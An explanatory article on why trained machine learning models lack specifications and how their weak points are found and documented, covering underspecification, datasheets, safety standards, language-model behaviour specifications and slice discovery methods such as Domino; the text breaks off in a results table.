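# Finding and documenting the weak points of trained AI models

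## Why a trained model comes without a list of its weak points

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure sets from data. Some models detect pedestrians for cars, some transcribe speech, and large language models write text. All models have weak points, which are kinds of input or situation in which a model fails clearly more often than is acceptable or usual for it. The people who make a model do not choose its weak points, so they have no list of them. They or others have to find the weak points by testing the finished model and examining its internals.

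Ordinary engineering produces much of that knowledge before a system is built. A requirements specification states what the system must do, how well, and under which conditions, such as how many people a footbridge must carry in how much wind. A design specification states how the parts are meant to work so that the system meets those requirements, with drawings, materials and tolerances (how far a part may depart from its drawn size and still do its job). Traceability links the two, so an engineer can look up which requirement each part serves. From these documents, she can work out which member of the bridge will give way first under an overload. Careful software engineers similarly divide a program into modules with stated inputs and outputs, so that a mistake in a payroll program's tax calculation has a definite location and limited consequences.

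### How training sets a model's behaviour

Training begins with an architecture, a fixed arrangement of simple calculations with blanks for numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, sometimes trillions. Researchers have no idea how to pick good values for them in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start with random ones. They also supply training data, in this case an enormous quantity of text, and an error measure, which turns each bad answer into a number. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

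| Ingredient | Who or what settles it | What record can exist |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Engineers | Code, with reasons if somebody wrote them down |
| Training data | Engineers, who collect, filter and label it | The data, and a description of where it came from |
| Error measure | Engineers | A formula in the code |
| Settings, such as the size of each nudge | Engineers, or a default value | A configuration file |
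| Starting values and order of the data | A random-number generator | The seed, a number that starts the generator |
| Final parameters | The adjusting algorithm | A file of numbers without reasons |

Nearly everything a user cares about depends on the last row, and no person chose any of the numbers in it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly describes the company's researchers as designing the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

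In an early self-driving experiment, Dean Pomerleau's van steered by a small neural network (a model built from many simple connected units), which became confused when a bridge appeared. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road. Grass was a spurious cue, a property that accompanied the right answer in the training data but did not make it right. Pomerleau had written no rule about grass to look up, and, according to Scientific American, he found the cause only after extensively testing how the software responded to different images.

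### Four things a trained model lacks

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), a paper from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, compares the development of a model with the conventional steps of requirements, design and verification, using automated driving as an example. It concludes that trained models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

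The requirements specification is missing because developers usually collect one body of data, split it, train on one part and test on the other. The two parts resemble each other, but nobody has stated how either relates to the conditions in which the model will be used. That relationship is hard to state. Pedestrians, for example, may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and Kuwajima and colleagues doubt that anyone can define unambiguously which of them an emergency braking function covers. Later work suggests that this problem remains. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, observe that an established method for consistency and traceability mainly suits deterministic systems. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a review of the software development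 life cycle, conventional techniques for gathering and checking requirements transfer poorly to machine learning, and the proposed replacements have been only weakly evaluated.

The DENSO engineers call the lack of a design specification "essential and unavoidable", because high-performing models get their quality from very many parameters learned from data, which engineers cannot specify by hand. They propose designing the training data carefully instead. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google made a related point in 2015 in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, writing that people need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. For example, an engineer who could write the full design of a pedestrian detector could program it directly, without training a model.

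This argument seems right about specifying a network in advance, but it leaves open whether somebody could work out a description of the finished network afterwards. OpenAI did so on a small scale. It forced the vast majority of connections in some language models to zero, then isolated the handful of connections that determine the closing quotation mark in a piece of Python code. Those models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained. In 2026, researchers still disagree about how much of a full-sized network anyone can understand.

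Interpretability is the ability to understand why a model gave the output it did. When a network processes an input, each of its units takes a value, called its activation. Kuwajima and colleagues define a black box as a system whose activations an observer can record without understanding what is going on. Robustness, the last of the four, is stability under small disturbances. An image model may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify it with high confidence after a change too slight for a person to notice. A test set of ordinary photographs does not contain such altered images, and it may also miss very rare situations.

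The same engineers tried to find out how much these lacks matter in practice, using SQuARE, an international standard for the quality of systems and software. They took 366 quantities that engineers count or measure under the standard, such as the number of failures during observation, and checked each against the four lacks. They marked 20 of the resulting 1,464 combinations as affected. Eight of these involved requirements, seven involved robustness, and five involved design or interpretability. The engineers call the impact of the last two small.

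That is a modest result for something "essential and unavoidable", but the count gives an entry about processing efficiency the same weight as one about failures, and it depends on a judgement of each pair. One of the five directly concerns unknown weak points. Safety engineers often install a critical component twice, so that the spare works when the first one fails. Kuwajima and colleagues note that people cannot in general know the strengths and weaknesses of an automatically trained model, and that a second model with similar weaknesses gives no protection because it fails on the same input. Without a list of weak points, an engineer cannot tell whether a second model would work when the first one fails.

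### Changing anything changes everything

A trained model can't be documented piece by piece, as a program can. The main reason is a principle that the Google group's paper calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with input signals *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce one total error, so how the model uses *x*₂ depends on the information *x*₁ already provides. If somebody alters the distribution of *x*₁, or adds or removes a signal, the weights of all the others may change the next time the model is trained. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to training settings, data selection and practically every other adjustment.

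Even fixing an error can do damage. In one example, a model receives a slightly inaccurate signal from another system and learns to fit the error, so its predictions suddenly change when the signal is corrected. Combining several models does not isolate the effects of a change either, because improving one model can make the whole less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

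Kuwajima and colleagues trace the principle that "changing anything changes everything" to the lack of a design specification. In a payroll program, the documentation of the tax module stays valid when the printing module changes. A model has no such boundary to contain the effects of a change, so a list of its weak points applies only to one set of parameters and has to be checked again after retraining. The principle is based on experience with systems in use, not on measurements of how large the changes typically are, so "everything may change" would be more exact.

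### What the available files do and do not tell

A reasonable objection is that the maker of a model already has everything, since the architecture, code, data and every parameter are stored on disk. This is more than a bridge engineer knows about her steel. Each of these files does contain some information about the model's failures.

A model's architecture and code determine what kind of input it can take and what calculations it can perform. This rules out some behaviour but settles little else. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same architecture, code and data, and differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the usual test they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On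 questions with subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies apparently treated a sentence as implied whenever all its words appeared in the other one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put this in general terms. Training looks for a model *f* with a low average error

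R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y the right answer, ℓ the error measure, and the average E runs over data of the same kind as the training data. Usually many different models come close to the lowest possible R. If training and testing respond only to R, they cannot tell these models apart, and the procedure returns an arbitrary one. Its behaviour on other kinds of data then depends on accidents such as the seed. The group found the effect in images, medical scans, text and health records.

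The training data reveal more than the code does. A person who reads them can see what is rare or absent, and can sometimes spot a spurious cue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, which anyone looking through the pictures could see. But the data show only which cues were available. The 100 copies of BERT were trained on data with the same shortcut, yet they relied on it to very different degrees.

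A model's parameters and code together determine what it computes for any input. But to learn the result, someone has to run the model on that input, and each new input needs another run. Quanta Magazine compares having all the parameters and activations to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and says that these numbers still do not let anyone predict the model's response to a new prompt.

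The evidence is mixed on whether training has become more consistent since BERT, which is an old and small model. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and finds highly consistent development across seeds, with some outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much word predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models converged again faster, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was lower on infrequent words.

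By contrast, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times with the same 460 hours of recordings and a different random seed each time. On held-out speech similar to the training recordings, the error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, whose recordings come from outside the training data, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the familiar speech did worst. On another test set, error rates for Black speakers, the group the system served worst, differed by up to 4.68 points. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports, from only three runs, that the seed mattered more than any deliberate change of data or method when adapting a model of 35 billion parameters.

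Large models may well become more similar from run to run. A list of weak points would then last longer, but someone would still have to compile it. McCoy and colleagues found 526 examples, out of 9,815, that all 100 copies got wrong. A few of these had doubtful labels, and others required counting or knowledge of the world. The researchers could not explain why some were hard for the models.

Few conventional programs have ideal documentation either. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) cites research on conventional systems that found missing reasons for design decisions and too few examples. The same IBM researchers watched developers document their own models. Recovering how one team had transformed a table of 25 columns and 1,000 rows took several hours over two days, even though the person who had done the work was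 still available. So part of the information missing about a trained model was once known and then forgotten, and better record-keeping would preserve it. Developers also found it difficult to state the conditions beyond which nobody should use their model. Better record-keeping would not help with that, because the developers never had the information.

### Looking from outside and from inside

The most common source of evidence about a finished model is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers that lets people compare models by score. A benchmark is a black-box method, which means it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can apply black-box methods to a model over the internet. These methods measure failures directly, but only on the inputs someone thought to try. White-box methods read or change the model's internal numbers (its parameters and activations),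 so they require access to the model itself.

A black-box test with swapped subjects and objects separated the copies of BERT that used grammar from those that used the shortcut. Later researchers compared the copies' parameters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they found the two groups in separate regions of low error, and that sorting the copies by region gives essentially the same division as sorting them by test result. The internal difference was detectable even though the usual benchmark gave both groups nearly the same score, but the grammar test was still needed to learn what the difference meant for users.

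Listing a model's weak points therefore takes both kinds of method, and the order matters. Investigators first state what the model must do and document its training data, since without a requirement nobody can say which outputs count as failures. Next they search existing test results for groups of cases with unusually many errors, because this takes little effort. Then they look for failures that no existing test contains. To explain the failures they have found, they trace wrong answers back to parts of the input and then examine features and circuits inside the network, using methods they should first have tried on models with deliberately planted faults. These steps produce suspicions, and controlled experiments have to confirm each one before it goes into the documents that users and regulators read.

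## Specifying what the model must do and recording what it was trained on

A trained model has no requirements specification or design specification, but its data can partly serve as both. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers and customers agree at the start on what the test data must contain, so that this specification serves as the requirements. The developers then design the training data to meet those requirements, which makes the training data an indirect design specification.

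When developers split one collection of data into training and test sets, the test set has the same gaps as the training set. For example, if the collection has no photographs of rainy nights, the model is neither trained nor tested on them.

### A table of conditions

The DENSO engineers give the example of a driving system that must tell pedestrians from vehicles. They divide its surroundings by weather and time of day and assign each combination a share of the test data, which should match the conditions the car will meet. Each combination also has its own error table, with limits on how often the model may mistake one kind of object for the other. On fine days, for instance, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because many people are out walking and they take priority. On fine nights it must recognise 85% of each.

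The table below uses the engineers' shares. For simplicity it has one accuracy per condition, and all four accuracies are invented.

| Condition | Share of test data | Invented accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 97% | 38.8 |
| Fine night | 30% | 95% | 28.5 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 93% | 18.6 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 91.9% |

The overall accuracy is A = Σ *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of cases in condition *i* and *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in that condition. This model's overall accuracy is 91.9%, but it gets four out of ten rainy-night cases wrong. It would pass a requirement of 90% overall, and it would still pass if its rainy-night accuracy fell to 41%. A separate requirement for each condition would catch the problem.

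The total also depends on how common each condition is. If fine days fell to 20% of driving and rainy nights rose to 30%, the same model would score 84.5%. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that conditions of use tend to drift away from the test data, so developers should keep comparing the two after release. Rare conditions are also harder to measure accurately. A test set of 1,000 images in the original proportions has only 100 rainy nights, so the model's 60% score on them has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Developers therefore need extra images of rare conditions, which they can give less weight when they calculate the total.

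Real roads vary in more than two ways. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a method called quantitative projection coverage, which reduces the work by covering combinations of only a few attributes at a time. Taken two at a time, the ten attributes give 720 pairs of values, and a single image covers 45 of them. Covering only pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

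There is less agreement on how to design the training data. The engineers suggest a cycle in which developers find the model's weak points, collect more of the data it handles badly and train it again. In 2019 they knew of no widely accepted process for doing this. Under an earlier criterion, a model needs more data when its training error is low and its test error is high, but developers can't use this to decide what kind of data to add. They can decide that from the results for each condition, which show that the model in the table needs more data from rainy nights. After retraining, the developers have to test all four conditions again.

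### Listing hazards before testing

A table of conditions covers only the attributes somebody thought of, and hazard lists make that thinking more systematic. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, had 1,469 manually entered risks when Kuwajima and colleagues wrote their paper. Its method is adapted from the hazard and operability study used in the chemical industry. An analyst takes one part of the situation, such as a light source, an object or the camera, and combines each of its properties with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For example, applying "more" to the brightness of a lamp identifies the hazard of an overexposed picture in which a pedestrian disappears.

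Developers can then check whether their test data contain each hazard. They can also weight the entries, because the same mistake is more serious in some settings than in others. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that missing a pedestrian may matter most on a city street by day, while missing a vehicle may matter most on a motorway at night. Because the catalogue covers general difficulties of seeing, it is much less likely to reveal a spurious cue found in only one dataset, such as the surgeons' ink marks in the skin cancer photographs.

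Failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers have used for decades, starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, a team writes down how it could fail, what the consequences would be and how anyone would notice. In machine learning, the steps include collecting data, labelling them, training and deployment. The team commonly rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings to decide what to deal with first. If labellers sometimes overlook pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, a team might score this failure at 288, from ratings of 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, since the test labels would contain the same mistake.

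That number is less exact than it looks, because the ratings are only rankings and a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A pump maker can base the frequency rating on records of earlier pumps, but for a new AI model the rating is largely a guess until someone runs tests. The list of possible failures is more useful than the number, because each entry suggests something to test.

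### Datasheets for datasets

Makers of electronic components supply datasheets with operating limits and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, first appeared in 2018 and proposed that datasets have datasheets too. To make one, the creators of a dataset write answers to seven groups of questions. A reader can use the answers to predict where a model trained on the data may fail.

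| Group of questions | What the creators record | Weaknesses a reader might predict |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money | Poor results on tasks the creators did not have in mind |
| Composition | What each example contains, which groups of people appear and how often, known errors, gaps and duplicates | Errors on rare or absent groups; test scores that duplicates have inflated |
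| Collection | How and when people gathered the examples, and how they chose them | Failures with other equipment, other sources or later years |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What people removed, changed or labelled, and whether they kept the raw data | Failures on untidy inputs that cleaning removed |
| Uses | Earlier uses, and tasks for which nobody should use the data | Repetition of problems from earlier uses |
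| Distribution | Who may obtain the data and on what terms | None directly, though outsiders can check only data they can obtain |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and whether updates will follow | Growing errors as the world changes |

These predictions are limited by what the creators know about their own data. A datasheet would have included the ink marks only if the person filling it in had noticed them. Even a complete datasheet does not show which cues a model will use, as the copies of BERT demonstrated.

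A record of the developers' expectations fills part of that gap. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) set out eight questions for developers to answer while they are designing the training process. They ask developers to give examples of desired behaviour and to say which features of the examples are relevant and what kinds of pattern the model should use. Later investigators can check whether the model meets these expectations. For example, many researchers assumed that a common type of image network recognises objects by building up increasingly complex shapes, but Enni and Assent recount later experiments showing that such networks relied heavily on texture. If developers have written down that they expect a network to use shape, investigators can recognise its reliance on texture as a fault in the design rather than just a curiosity.

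### What car and aircraft standards require

Safety engineers have since turned much of this advice into formal procedures. The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) method, published in 2021, has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a written argument that the evidence is sufficient. They must also show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced with respect to the safety requirements. The final verification uses data that the people training the model have not seen.

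In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends earlier car standards to machine learning. Those standards dealt with faulty components and with functions that work as designed but perform inadequately. Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers derive the model's requirements from the vehicle's and give each dataset its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. This addresses much of what Kuwajima and colleagues found missing in 2019.

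Conventional aviation software needs a traceable link from each requirement to the code, which nobody can supply for learned parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addresses this problem with an approach it calls learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) shifts much of the required evidence to the data and the training process. Applicants define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and show that their data represent it completely enough. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on detailed specifications that would give this approach a regulatory form.

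None of these documents specifies how accurate a pedestrian detector must be on a rainy night. Manufacturers have to propose and defend a figure, which at least forces them to consider rainy nights separately.

### Behaviour specifications for language models

All these procedures assume that somebody can describe the conditions of use. Users of a general-purpose language model may ask for a sonnet, a tax calculation or advice about a sick child, and developers cannot list every possible request. Some developers instead publish a behaviour specification, a document that describes in ordinary language how the model should respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution.

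OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". In engineering terms, it is a requirements specification rather than a design specification. It contains hard rules, which users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. Each section has one of five levels of authority, and when two rules conflict, the one with higher authority applies. Examples show how to apply the rules in difficult cases. OpenAI usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model that departs from it may be faulty or may predate the rule.

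Unlike the driving example with its percentages, the Model Spec does not state how often each kind of request occurs or what failure rate is acceptable, which limits what a test against it can show. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts on 225 clauses and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by frequency in real use. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones without attempts to trick the model, and the automated grader was GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model.

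*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison by outside researchers, tested models from three developers against each developer's own specification. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each statement in the specifications, then had each developer's models answer them and grade the answers. Anthropic's models met their specification in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. These figures do not rank the companies well because each had a different document to satisfy, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier research system called Sparrow. The researchers also selected prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the percentages do not show how often the models comply in ordinary use. Still, when a developer's own model grades an answer as breaking the developer's rules, there is a problem in the training, the grading or the rules.

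### Vague rules

Sometimes a model gets a low compliance score because the rules are flawed. Ahmed and colleagues tested an OpenAI statement that told the model to try to prevent imminent harm in dangerous situations, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant, even though the situation called for CPR. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that the models neglected people in danger.

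Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems. They paired values from a list of 3,307, such as task adherence with business optimisation, and had language models write requests in which the two conflict. In one, an employee wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed.

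The researchers reasoned that models trained on the same specification should disagree most where it is unclear. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, all five answers had compliance problems 1.1% of the time. Among requests on which the models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. In some of these cases, an instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with the safety rules, so both helping and refusing violated part of the spec.

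Three language models judged compliance, and their disagreements are perhaps the more informative result. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while another objected that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate, and the specification allows both readings. In another case, models refused to explain how to build a firearm. The judges passed every refusal, whether or not it included useful safety advice, so the specification could not distinguish a good answer from a barely acceptable one.

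Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of bad rules, however. Models also differ because of their training and abilities, and they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way, leaving no disagreement to detect. The five OpenAI models date from before GPT-5, and OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. But Guo and Wolfe ran into the same difficulty in 2026. They write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading an answer, but grading became more accurate when they added a short note to each prompt explaining what compliance meant for that prompt.

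### Contradictory rules

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text directly, without testing any model's compliance. They divided the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules, each with a precondition P (when it applies) and a postcondition Q (what the model must then do). Two rules *i* and *j* of equal authority are inconsistent if

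there is a situation *s* in which Pᵢ(*s*) and Pⱼ(*s*) both hold, and no response satisfies both Qᵢ(*s*) and Qⱼ(*s*),

after taking into account any exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. Checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, so the researchers sorted related rules into 32 groups. They then had Claude Opus 5 search each group five times. For every contradiction it reported, the model had to give a concrete situation and explain why the rest of the document did not resolve the conflict.

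This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the same model was not asked for an explanation, it reported 221 candidates from the same groups, and only three were real. When it received the whole document in a single prompt, reviewers confirmed none of its 16 reports.

In one confirmed case, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. One rule forbids changes that the user did not request, while another requires code that runs. A second case is an automated translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model should translate without comment, but it should also point out false premises. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August update had clarified how to handle false premises, so revising one rule carefully does not guarantee that it fits the others.

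At least one of the five contradictions is doubtful by the researchers' own definition. In that case, a parent who has put a child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows the model to be polite to avoid worsening certain anxieties about body image, and another forbids flattery. A model can obey both by not using the permission. The total may also be too low, since the method compares only pairs of rules at the same level of authority. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began discussing the cases internally. On present evidence, vague wording looks like a bigger obstacle to testing than outright contradiction.

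### Statements without tests

A clear and consistent requirement still needs a test. Guo and Wolfe's prompts address 225 clauses, whereas Xie and colleagues counted 405 rules in a later version of the same document. The two groups divided the text differently, but 126 of the 405 rules lacked the kind of label OpenAI uses to organise its test prompts.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) treated developers' published safety claims as requirements and found a similar shortfall. They collected 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards (release documents with safety results) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

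The researchers then searched 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, an established benchmark of unsafe requests, for ones that could test the 29 claims. They found at least one for 17 of the claims, though some of these matches are debatable. For example, they paired a request for racial slurs with a claim that Claude Opus 4.8 produced no stereotyped outputs. Anthropic had made that claim while reporting results on a particular set of bias questions, and if it covers only those questions, the request does not test it. The other 12 claims had no applicable prompt, although the benchmark covers the same broad subjects.

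## Finding groups of cases where the model fails in existing test results

By the time anyone looks for a model's weak points, the model has usually been through some tests, and sorting the old results is cheaper than running new ones. A model that scores 92% on 10,000 cases has made 800 mistakes, and many of them may have something in common. An error slice is a group of test cases that share a describable property and on which the model does worse than average. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure how much worse by the gap

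Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy of *f* on D − accuracy of *f* on Φ,

where *f* is the model, D is the set of all cases and Φ is the group. They say that the model underperforms on a group if the gap exceeds 20 percentage points. The invented driving model of the previous section got 91.9% of all cases right but only 60% of rainy nights, which is a gap of 31.9 points.

The limit of 20 points is a choice, and so is the comparison with all cases. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, compare a group with the cases outside it and use a limit of 10 points. The two measures are related. If the group makes up a share *p* of the cases,

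Gap = (1 − *p*) × (accuracy outside the group − accuracy inside it).

Rainy nights make up a tenth of the driving data, so their gap to the overall figure (31.9 points) is close to their gap to the other cases (35.4 points). For a group that makes up half of the data, the gap to the overall figure is only half the gap to the other cases. A large weak group can therefore look fairly harmless when compared with the overall figure, because it pulls that figure down.

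If every case has a label for weather or time of day, a table of the model's error rate for each label is enough to find the weak groups. But most test data have few such labels. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website where developers share test results. The developers had grouped their cases by 17 properties, nearly all of which were existing labels or things a short program can work out, such as the language or length of a text. Properties like "the answer depends on knowledge of the world" were missing, although researchers who study errors by hand often suspect such properties of causing them.

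### How Domino finds unlabelled groups

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of cases where a model fails, even if the data doesn't label those groups. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, and those patients could die if they aren't diagnosed. The hospital's data may not record which X-rays show a drain. Domino, an algorithm developed by Eyuboglu and colleagues at Stanford, searches for groups like this in three steps.

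1. **Embed the cases.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a case, so that similar cases have similar numbers. Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model, such as CLIP, that has learned from images paired with text. An image and a phrase that fits it get similar numbers.
2. **Cluster them, taking the errors into account.** Domino assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups, and adjusts the groups to maximise

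   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(*y*ᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Here Sⱼ is group *j*. For case *i*, *z*ᵢ is the embedding, *y*ᵢ is the right answer and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's answer.
3. **Describe each group.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks, from thousands of candidate phrases, the one whose embedding best matches the difference.

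The last two factors in the formula distinguish Domino from ordinary clustering. If γ is 0, they drop out and Domino groups X-rays only by how they look. A higher γ favours groups whose X-rays all share one correct label and one predicted label, such as collapsed lungs that the model labelled healthy. If γ is too high, each group contains one kind of mistake but its X-rays have nothing else in common. The subtraction in the third step removes whatever all collapsed lungs share and leaves what is specific to this group.

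Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings in which they had created a known weak group by making one kind of case rare in the data, tying it to a misleading cue or giving it wrong labels. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of group. But on photographs with a misleading cue, Domino did worse than a much cruder method that only sorts cases by the right answer and the model's answer.

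Domino, a tool for finding groups of cases where a model fails, missed nearly two thirds of the groups known to exist. Its developers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

### Later tests of slice discovery

Those figures are from 2022, and newer comparisons show how much they depend on the data. A common measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that really belong to the weak group. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Domino scores only about 0.25 on NICO++, which has many more kinds of object and background. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports results between 0.41 and 0.86 on four datasets. Its figures for Waterbirds are only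 0.53 to 0.72, perhaps because the search used cases from the training data, where few birds appear against the unusual background.

Precision at 10 also overstates how well the algorithms work. For one Waterbirds model, 53% of the ten most typical cases in Domino's groups belonged to the weak group, but only 5% of all the cases in those groups did. Descriptions of the groups can also mislead. When Konforti and colleagues used Domino's method to describe a group of women whose sex a model had misclassified, one of the keywords was "man", which repeated the model's wrong answer without explaining it. Their own method, which groups errors by concepts inside the model, avoids this problem but works only on models built around such concepts.

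Zhang and colleagues at Apple reverse Domino's order and start with the descriptions. A language model proposes descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", drawing partly on general knowledge and partly on captions of the test images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this check because the errors followed no consistent trend.

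To test the method, three experienced researchers defined 42 weak groups in the mistakes of real vision models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to them. On the object detection groups, the method reached a precision at 10 of 0.73. The next-best method, which combines short tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", reached 0.63, and an older clustering method reached 0.28. The new method produced 102 descriptions to read, compared with 3,666 tag combinations. Zhang and colleagues count 74% of their descriptions as relevant to a real weak group, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

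The comparison's setup somewhat favours the new method. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed the descriptions and judged their relevance. The researchers had also replaced the models' answers with correct ones everywhere outside the 42 groups, so the data lacked the scattered errors of a real test. A retraining experiment is more convincing. When the researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles, its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while retraining on all the bicycle images equally raised it only to 28.6.

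### What people conclude from slices

Scores against known groups don't measure whether a person can look at twenty pictures and work out what is wrong with the model. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a controlled study. They trained an image model on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups of photographs from Domino, four from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's mistakes, for a total of 60 groups, 40 of them from the algorithms.

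The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from, and three participants saw each group. For each group, participants looked at 20 photographs, described where the model seemed to fail, marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write.

This produced 180 hypotheses, which the researchers then tried to test. For a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", they picked out by hand up to 40 broccoli photographs that fitted. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on this new sample was more than 20 points below its accuracy on broccoli in general. They found fewer than 15 suitable photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136.

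| What participants saw | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
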